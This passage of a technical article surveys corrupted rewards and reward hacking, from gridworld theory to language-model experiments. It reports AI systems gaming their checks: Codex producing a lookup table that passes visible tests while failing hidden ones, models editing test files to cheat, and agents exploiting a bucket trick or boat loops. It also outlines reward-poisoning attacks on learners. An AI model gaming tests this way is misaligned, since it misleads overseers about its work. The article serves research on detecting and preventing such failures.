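Finding the corrupt states isn't always enough to act optimally. Suppose the false reading of 1 is in state 5 instead. The agent can tell that state 5 is corrupt and worth between 0.3 and 0.5, but state 4 is worth 0.4, so either state could be the better choice. By the bound for two environments, every policy loses at least ½ (0.5 + 0.4 − 0.8) = 0.05 per step in one of the two extreme cases. Mancuso and colleagues therefore guarantee an optimal policy only if some optimal policy avoids all corrupt states. The agent finds it by giving each corrupt state the lowest true reward it could have. They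 also suggest using the limits to decide which state to ask a supervisor about, and in this example one question about state 5 would be enough to identify the better choice.

### The gridworld tests

Mancuso and colleagues tested a version of the procedure that checks the states on each of the agent's trajectories instead of the whole state space. This version needs a stronger third condition, because the corrupt states have to stand out on every trajectory. They used two 25-cell grids, where the true reward rises from 6 at the far edges to 10 at the goal. In the first grid, two corner cells with a true reward of 6 have an observed reward of 11. The second grid has two more corrupt cells, which lie on the best route to the goal.

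A standard learner that saw only the readings went straight to a corrupt corner in both grids. It observed a total reward of 73 per episode but earned a true reward of 48. These totals fit an episode of eight steps, three in cells worth 6 and five in the corner. The learner that corrected its readings earned a true reward of 64, the same as a learner that saw the true rewards.

The corrected learner needed 57,000 episodes in the first grid and 94,380 in the second, respectively 1.81 and 2.08 times as many as the learner that saw the true rewards. Mancuso and colleagues warn that these counts are noisy. Because the corrupt cells were easy to find, they suspect that the learner used the extra episodes to distinguish the best policy from others that were nearly as good. The uncorrected learner settled on its bad policy after about 5,000 episodes.

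The second grid doesn't meet the condition for the guarantee, since the best route passes through a corrupt cell. The method still worked because the same route remained the best when the lowest possible rewards replaced the true ones in the corrupt cells.

### Errors that do not stand out

The method fails when the error is smooth and widespread. Suppose the five states again have true rewards of 0.1 to 0.5, but readings of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. No two readings conflict, so the procedure marks nothing. The agent settles in state 1 and loses 0.4 per step. It cannot detect the error, because the same readings would appear if state 1 were the best.

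A cluster of errors can be worse. Suppose states 1, 2 and 3 all have false readings of 1, while states 4 and 5 correctly show 0.4 and 0.5. Each false reading conflicts with two states, but each correct one conflicts with three. The procedure marks states 4 and 5 as corrupt and then stops, because the remaining false readings do not conflict with one another. Scoring by number of conflicts works like a majority vote, so it fails here because most of the readings are false. The boat's lagoon may be such a cluster, since the boat circles through many neighbouring states whose readings are all too high.

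The method also relies on the designers to choose the right distance. If they allowed a change of 0.8 per step in the five-state example, the false reading of 1 would no longer conflict with anything. If they allowed only 0.05, correct readings would conflict with one another. Mancuso and colleagues leave learning the distance from data to future work.

### Errors that come and go

The corrupt states discussed so far give the same false reading on every visit. In Maity and Mitra's model, each reading is instead false with probability ε, where ε is less than one half.

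Revisiting a state helps if each reading is independently wrong with probability ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and correct readings have no random noise. After 25 visits to a state, the chance that 13 or more readings are wrong is about 0.04 percent, so their median is almost certainly the true reward. Now suppose instead that a fifth of the states are corrupt and the agent visits all states equally often. A fifth of its readings are still wrong, but in a corrupt state all 25 give the same wrong value.

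The assumption excludes the mirror because too many readings would be false there. If a state is worth 0.9 and about 80 percent of its readings are 0.9, at least those readings would be false in the mirror, where the state is worth 0.1, but the assumption allows only 20 percent to be false.

With noisy rewards, the learner cannot take a simple median. Maity and Mitra's algorithm removes extreme readings before averaging the rest, and rejects implausibly large averages. Its remaining error does not depend on the size of the false rewards, but the upper bound on that error grows if the learner rarely tries some action in some state, and their lower bound has no such term. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, closed this gap with a learner that collects a large batch of data before each update. This algorithm also tolerates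 false reports about which state comes next, whereas an agent in a CRMDP always knows its state. Both algorithms learn from a policy that keeps trying every action in every state.

### Errors that an attacker can aim

In Maity and Mitra's model, an adversary chooses what a false reading shows but not when one occurs. Without this restriction, a low overall share of errors gives no protection, because the errors can all fall in one state. Suppose room A is worth 0.8 and room B is worth 0.3, and an attacker makes every reading in A show 0. A typical learner soon prefers B and returns to A perhaps 100 times in 10,000 steps. Only 1 percent of its readings are false, yet it loses 0.5 on nearly every step.

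In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) worked out when an attack of this kind succeeds. The attacker wants the learner to follow a target policy, but the total size of its changes to the rewards must grow more slowly than the number of episodes. They consider linear MDPs, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features of each state and action.

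The attacker looks for a false reward function that makes the target policy strictly the best in every state it visits, without changing the rewards the policy itself collects. If such a function exists, the attack needs little corruption, because a learner with low regret soon follows the target policy almost all the time and the attacker alters rewards only when the learner deviates. If none exists, there is some standard learner, with no special defences, that can be forced onto the target policy only with an amount of corruption proportional to the number of episodes. The attacker can determine which case applies by solving one convex optimisation problem.

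An attack can fail when the learner knows that rewards are linear. Suppose each option's reward is its feature times an unknown number θ, whose true value is 0.8. Option A has feature 1 and reward 0.8, while B has feature 0.5 and reward 0.4. To make the learner prefer B without changing B's reward, the attacker must keep θ at 0.8, but then A's reward is still higher. Knowledge of smoothness similarly protected the learner in the row of states. In the example with rooms A and B, the two rewards were unrelated, so the attacker could change one without affecting the other.

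An assumption that limits the total amount of corruption excludes the boat race, a standard example of a corrupted reward, because the boat keeps collecting false points for as long as it stays in the lagoon. The assumption still allows the needle in the haystack, where corruption hides a good state. The learner soon stops visiting that state, so hiding it takes little corruption in total.

### Checkers that are wrong at random

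The difference between random and recurring errors also explains much of the evidence on language models. In one of the experiments by Plesner and colleagues, a model wrote a group of programs for each task, and with probability p the checker reversed all the test results for the group. In effect, the model trained in the mirror environment for that group. A reversal exactly negates the signal that tells the model which programs to imitate, so the average signal is

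(1 − p) × signal − p × signal = (1 − 2p) × signal.

At p = 0.3, the average signal keeps 40 percent of its strength and points in the right direction. At p = 0.5, the average signal is zero, and at p = 1 the model would always be in the mirror environment. The measured results broadly follow this pattern, with small losses up to p = 0.3 and a large drop starting at p = 0.4.

The effect of corruption depends on more than its average rate. When Plesner and colleagues reversed results at a rate of 10 percent, the model's best score was 0.864 if they reversed them for single programs and 0.891 if they reversed them for whole groups, compared with 0.900 with a clean checker. Most of these comparisons rest on only a few training runs.

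Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a task came up, so no program was permanently misjudged. They acknowledge that "real verifiers have asymmetric errors and persistent biases". *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) starts from that remark and studies errors that recur on the same tasks because a real test suite misses certain mistakes.

When the same errors recur, the error rate depends on what the model does. Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums with a checker that accepted any answer close enough to the correct one. By about the 50th training step, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, and progress stalled. In another comparison, training collapsed when the checker's errors were asymmetric around the correct answer, but only stalled when they were symmetric, even at a higher error rate. Models have less to exploit when errors are more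 random. Gupta and Joshi found that models did not learn to exploit a trigger word that earned a false reward only half the time.

Errors tied to particular tasks are not always so harmful. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which 40 percent of mathematics questions had their rewards reversed. The model's score still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent without errors. When 50 percent were reversed, it learned nothing. One likely reason is that the model uses the same skills on all the questions, so the correct rewards outweigh the reversed ones when they are the majority. An agent in a CRMDP lacks this advantage unless we assume that its states have something in common.

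### Rewards that correlate with the true reward

Designers often choose a reward because, in the behaviour they have seen, it correlates with what they want. Laidlaw and colleagues assume a positive correlation r between the observed and true rewards over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. In one of their simulations, the observed reward is the average speed of traffic and the true reward depends on commuting times. The two correlate when people drive normally, but an agent that maximises average speed stops cars on the on-ramps so that highway traffic can flow freely.

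The assumption excludes the mirror because reversing the true rewards changes the correlation from r to −r. If the reference policy splits its time between the two rooms, only the top row of the two-room table has a positive correlation, so the agent can safely choose A.

Maximising the observed reward can fail even when it correlates highly with the true reward. Suppose a boat's reference policy spends half its time in good states, where the true reward is 1 and the observed reward is 0.8. It spends 49 percent of its time in poor states, where both rewards are 0, and 1 percent in a lagoon, where the true reward is 0 and the observed reward is 1. The correlation is 0.97, but an agent that maximises the observed reward moves into the lagoon and earns no true reward.

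Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the agent for spending its time differently from the reference policy. They measure the difference by

χ² = (average of μ/μ₀ over the time the agent spends) − 1,

where μ and μ₀ are the shares of time that the agent and the reference policy spend in a given state and action. Always staying in the lagoon gives χ² = 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. Let Δ be the agent's gain in true reward over the reference policy, and Δ̂ its gain in observed reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. They prove that

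Δ ≥ (1/r) × [Δ̂ − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

provided the agent never does anything that the reference policy never does. If the right-hand side is positive, the agent is certain to do better than the reference policy.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask for the best policy against the worst true reward function with correlation r. One can split any such function into a part that follows the observed reward, with weight r, and a remainder uncorrelated with it, with weight √(1 − r²). The first part contributes r × Δ̂ to the agent's gain. The worst possible remainder gives

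Δ ≥ r × Δ̂ − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − Δ̂²).

The next table shows both bounds for the boat, assuming the reference policy has an average true reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Policy | Observed reward | χ² | True reward guaranteed by Laidlaw and colleagues | True reward guaranteed by Liu and colleagues | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.41 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
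| Good states only | 0.80 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Lagoon only | 1 | 99 | Below 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both bounds favour the good states, although the lagoon has the highest reading.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in several simulations, including the traffic problem, insulin dosing, lockdown policy and the grid with the tomato plants. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better.

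| Simulation | Reference policy | Maximising observed reward | With the penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented the disasters in the second column and improved on the reference policy every time, though only slightly for lockdowns. However, these results are for the best penalty strength, and Liu and colleagues point out that Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose it. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose the penalty strength this way.

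### What a correlation leaves open

Both guarantees compare the agent with the reference policy, not with the best policy, so they don't make the true reward learnable. Suppose a reference policy spends equal time in three rooms, with readings of 1, 1 and 0. The true rewards are either 1, 0.5 and 0 or 0.5, 1 and 0. The correlation between the readings and the true rewards is 0.87 in both cases, but every policy loses at least ½ (1 + 1 − 1.5) = 0.25 per step relative to the best policy in one of them.

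The correlation also places no limits on the rewards in states that the reference policy never visits. If one of those states has a high reward, an agent can't seek it and remain covered by the guarantees. In theory the penalty for visiting these states is infinite, but the programs have to estimate it. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with the original method still spent some time in such states, and that better estimates reduced that time.

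Someone also has to choose r, which can't be inferred from any amount of observed reward. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. They also tried assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which limits the rewards considered in the worst case. This helped when the list of features was right, but the advantage shrank when the true reward depended on a feature missing from the list.

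Finally, staying close to a reference policy helps little if that policy is bad. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* deals with this case by asking people to compare the agent's behaviour with the reference policy's, then learning a correction to the observed reward from their answers. The method leaves the reward alone where it agrees with people's preferences, and elsewhere it tends to lower the reward of the behaviour they disliked. This suits rewards that are too high in a few places, like the boat's score. The comparisons also give the agent evidence it can't get from its readings, because people who care about the true reward would give opposite answers in an environment and in its mirror.

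## How to check a real training setup against the theorem

Many real training setups, like the one with human comparisons, give the agent evidence beyond its reward readings, but the theorem covers only agents that learn from nothing but states and observed rewards. A designer can check whether the theorem matters for a particular setup in five steps:

1. List everything the agent learns from.
2. Construct a rival account of the true reward that predicts the same data but calls for different behaviour.
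3. Name the assumption that excludes the rival.
4. Ask what evidence supports that assumption.
5. Estimate the loss if the assumption is false.

The list in step 1 should include written instructions, demonstrations, corrections by supervisors and whatever the agent learned in earlier training. It should also record which information each part of the system receives. For example, a program that picks the best of several agents may receive only their scores.

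The mirror environment is a natural starting point for step 2, but a milder rival is often more plausible, such as one in which the state with the highest reading is worthless. The designer can ignore any rival under which the planned behaviour is still best. But failing to think of a rival doesn't prove that the agent can learn the true reward, because a group of environments can be unlearnable even when every pair in it is harmless.

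The evidence in step 4 must come from outside the reward signal, because the rival predicts every reading the signal will ever give. Step 5 uses the bound for two environments, ½ [best(μ₁) + best(μ₂) − J], where J is the most one policy can collect across both. The planned policy may lose far more than this bound, so the designer should calculate its loss separately.

### The bucket and the sprinkler

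In the tomato-watering gridworld built by Leike and colleagues, an agent waters plants by walking onto their tiles. Each plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step. The observed reward is the number of plants that look watered, and the true reward is the number that are actually watered. On one tile, the agent puts a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered.

Leike and colleagues ask how the agent could know that using the bucket is a trick and not "an ingenious solution, such as turning on a sprinkler". They trained two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and both learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants.

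These agents learned only from the grid they saw and the reward. The obvious rival explanation is that the bucket tile is a sprinkler, but this predicts slightly different data. Suppose the agent waters every plant, stands on the bucket tile for 50 steps and then leaves. Only about 22 percent of the plants will still be wet, whereas a sprinkler would have kept them all wet. So the agent can discover that the tile doesn't water anything.

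The agent can't discover whether the designers care about the plants being wet. "The designers want wet plants" and "the designers want the agent to stand on a particular tile" can both fit everything it sees. Assuming that the true reward depends on the plants' actual condition, regardless of where the agent is, rules out the second explanation. The designers know this assumption is true because they chose the task, but no reward reading supports it.

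To treat this as a CRMDP, we have to include the real condition of every plant in the state. The corrupt states are then those where the agent is on the bucket tile and at least one plant is dry. There are many of them, but their share of all states is only about one divided by the number of tiles the agent can stand on, so q is small relative to the total number of states. The error is systematic because the bucket works every time. The reward is correct on all other tiles, but this helps only an agent that has been told so. The model also assumes that the agent knows its state, which is no longer true when it is under the bucket.

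*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) roughly estimates the best possible scores per episode at about 15 for the true reward and 55 for the observed reward. Suppose honest watering earns 15 under both accounts of the true reward, while the bucket tile is worth either 0 or 55. The bound on the loss is then ½ (15 + 55 − 55) = 7.5 points per episode. An agent that always uses the bucket loses all 15 points if the designers want wet plants.

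### Language models in the gridworlds

A language model starts with knowledge that A2C and Rainbow lacked, because its training data includes text about gardens, buckets and sprinklers. Çağatan and Zhao turned the gridworlds into text and ran four models on them without any further training. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in each world, spread over five random seeds. The table gives the average scores in two of the worlds.

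| Model | Tomatoes, observed | Tomatoes, true | Boat race, observed | Boat race, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 | −18.98 | −14.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 | 24.07 | 48.42 |

In the tomato-watering task, three of the four models collected a lot of false reward. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's observed and true scores were identical in every seed, so it apparently never used the bucket while a plant was dry. Çağatan and Zhao say the gaps between the other models' scores are consistent with exploiting the bucket.

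That reading needs some care because the prompts contained the grid, the agent's symbol, the possible moves and a short history of earlier observations and moves, but neither the goal nor any rewards. The models were therefore guessing what to do from their prior training, not learning from a corrupted reward. A model may have moved the agent onto the bucket tile without inferring what the tile was for.

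A model can guess the designers' wishes very well. Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out that it should go round the boat track and did so almost without a mistake. A guess can also be right by accident. In another gridworld, where a good agent leaves its off switch alone, the same model scored well because it mistook the tile that shuts it down for an item to collect. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its true score in the boat race from −9.06 to 21.96, a large gain from one instruction, but still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without being told.

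Knowledge from pretraining doesn't change the observed rewards, but it gives the agent a reason to dismiss some rival hypotheses about the true reward, such as that the designers want a robot to stand under a bucket. If those hypotheses were real possibilities, the theorem's bound would apply to a language model as it does to any other policy.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. They did not include tomato watering in this training. In the boat race, the models learned to step back and forth on one arrow tile. The two largest ended with an observed score of about 22 and a true score near 0. Changes to the training, including a longer history and prompts that encouraged exploration, did not fix similar failures.

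They call this a failure of exploration because the models settled on the trick before trying a lap, but that can be only part of the explanation. The model that completed laps had an observed score of 24, and the models that went nowhere had 22, so even a learner that had explored everything would have had almost no reason to prefer the laps.

### A one-bit danger signal

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gave two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, one extra piece of evidence. After each episode, the model learned which of its steps had been dangerous, but not why or by how much. It then rewrote a short list of rules for itself and tried again. The experiment covered five of the gridworlds, again excluding the tomato one, and used three rounds of three episodes and three random seeds.

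In one of these worlds, a box blocks the way to a goal. Pushing the box straight down is quicker but leaves it stuck in a corner.

| Route | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Take the detour | 43 | 43 |

Without the signal, both models usually pushed the box into the corner, but with it, both had a median true reward of 43 in the last round. Claude's rules listed entering the box's tile from the north as dangerous and from the west as safe.

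Under the rival account, nobody minds where the box ends up. The bound is ½ (45 + 43 − 86) = 1 point per episode, because the detour is nearly as good as the shortcut under that account. A designer who had calculated this could have told the agent to take the detour whichever account was true, since the detour loses at most 2 points and the shortcut may lose 8.

The signal works because Gallego computed it from the true reward. If nobody minded about the box, there would be no warning, so the two accounts now predict different data and one warning is enough to tell them apart. The signal adds a new input, whereas pretrained knowledge narrows the possibilities beforehand. The models needed both, because they had to turn a bare warning into a sensible rule, and Gallego found that they could not do this without a detailed description of how the world worked.

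Gallego also reports that reflection on reward alone made behaviour worse. In the boat race, Claude began with a perfect true score of 20 and, in a typical run, fell to −10 after two rounds without the signal. This is weaker evidence of reward hacking than it sounds, because the observed reward fell too, from 10 to −5. The comparison prompt also stated "No safety warnings" after every episode, whatever had happened, so the model was falsely reassured as well as lacking the signal.

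A warning signal can also be corrupt. When Gallego added false alarms to half of all safe steps, the true reward fell by 15 percent on average, but by 59 percent in the most sensitive world. These false alarms were random, and the models could partly filter them out by comparing episodes. The experiment did not include missed alarms, which Gallego expects to be worse. In the tomato example, a monitor with its own camera on the plants would warn about the bucket, while one that relied on the agent's view would miss it every time.

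### A coding agent and its tests

Developers often judge a coding agent's work by running automated tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far such tests can mislead. It contains 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel, each with a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can see and run the first set, which checks one feature at a time. The second set is hidden from the agent and checks the same features in combination, as a real user would use them. The difference between the two pass rates shows how much the visible score overstates the program's quality.

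In the most striking case, OpenAI's agent Codex worked on a C compiler under the control of AIDE, a search program that keeps developing whichever version scores best. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but a later one was a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs to stored answers.

| Version | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 53% | 43% |
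| Table of answers | 97% | 0% |

AIDE chose the table.

Step 1 matters here because two programs use the tests with different evidence. The language model is given the specification and learned in training what a compiler is, while AIDE's choice depends on the visible scores. The theorem is therefore much more relevant to AIDE than to the language model.

The true reward could be the visible score or the hidden score. Both possibilities fit the visible scores exactly, but they favour different versions. The bound is ½ (0.97 + 0.43 − 0.97), or about 0.22, so any rule that uses only the visible scores loses at least 22 percentage points in one of the two cases. AIDE's rule loses 43 points if the hidden score is the true reward. That case could be ruled out by assuming that a program that passes the visible tests will pass others like them. A few hidden tests can check this assumption directly,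 and here they showed it was false.

A state in this setup is a task together with a submitted program. It is safe if the tests cover every case that matters, which is possible for a function with a handful of inputs but not for a compiler. q is not small either, because for every correct program there are very many wrong ones that give the same answers on the visible tests. Tasks had 59 visible tests on average. The errors are systematic, because a wrong program that passes a set of tests will pass them every time.

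Deliberate tricks like the table were rare. More often, the agent built each feature separately and the parts didn't work together. One database program passed all its visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. The worst gaps between visible and hidden test results grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap for the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened the gap for the compiler by 25 points.

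Flawed tests do not always do much harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports on training small language models to solve short programming problems, using either the roughly three original tests for each problem or about a hundred extra ones. After 400 training steps, the main model scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on new problems when trained with the original tests than when trained with the extra ones. The share of wrong programs that earned a reward also did not grow during training.

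The same experiment included an easy way to gather evidence for step 4 before training. The untrained model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the extra tests checked the accepted ones for errors. The problems where this check found that wrong solutions had been accepted were largely the ones where false rewards later occurred, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On closer inspection, however, only about half of the rewarded programs that the extra tests rejected were definitely wrong.

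### Common mistakes

A low error rate at the start of training is a poor guide when the errors are systematic, because the model can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues saw training collapse completely even where the checker had accepted very few wrong answers at first. People who cite a low error rate as reassurance often mistake systematic errors for noise. Submitting the same output several times is a simple way to tell the two apart. More readings will help if the verdict changes, but not if the same wrong verdict comes back every time.

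It is also easy to mistake correlated checks for independent ones. If three checks each miss 10 percent of faults independently, all three will miss one fault in a thousand. If they share a blind spot, all three may miss as many as one in ten. The database program passed every visible test because each test covered only one feature, so the passes were no evidence that the features worked in combination. AI judges carry a similar risk. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that such judges pass on their own blind spots, and that a model and its judge may come to share them during training.

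Corruption that affects few of the possible behaviours can still affect much of what the agent does. If one option in a hundred is overrated, an agent that tries 100 options at random has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one overrated option, and an agent that tries 1,000 is almost certain to find one. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, measured something similar with number puzzles in which a model could cheat by editing the test file. They first trained models on about 15,600 worked examples, of which 1.2 percent happened to contain cheating, and then rewarded the models for passing the test. One model ended up cheating on more than 96 percent of the puzzles. Without the examples, only two of eight models learned to cheat, and one of the larger models did not learn to cheat even with them. How fast rare errors spread therefore depends on the learner as well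 as the reward.

The errors may also be concentrated in certain kinds of task, which an average error rate over all tasks would hide. *EvilGenie* (2025), another test of coding agents, found far more cheating on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, although only nine of its 154 problems were ambiguous.

Finally, Everitt and colleagues proved a limit on what an agent can learn from its rewards. Some people cite the theorem against systems that have other evidence, but it does not imply that a language model with a written specification, a human reviewer or a working danger signal must fail to learn what its designers want. Nor does it explain every failure of such a system, because an agent may know what its designers want and still pursue the reward. Codex had the specification for the C compiler and had already written a genuine compiler, so it is hard to believe that it built the table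 because it could not tell what the user wanted.
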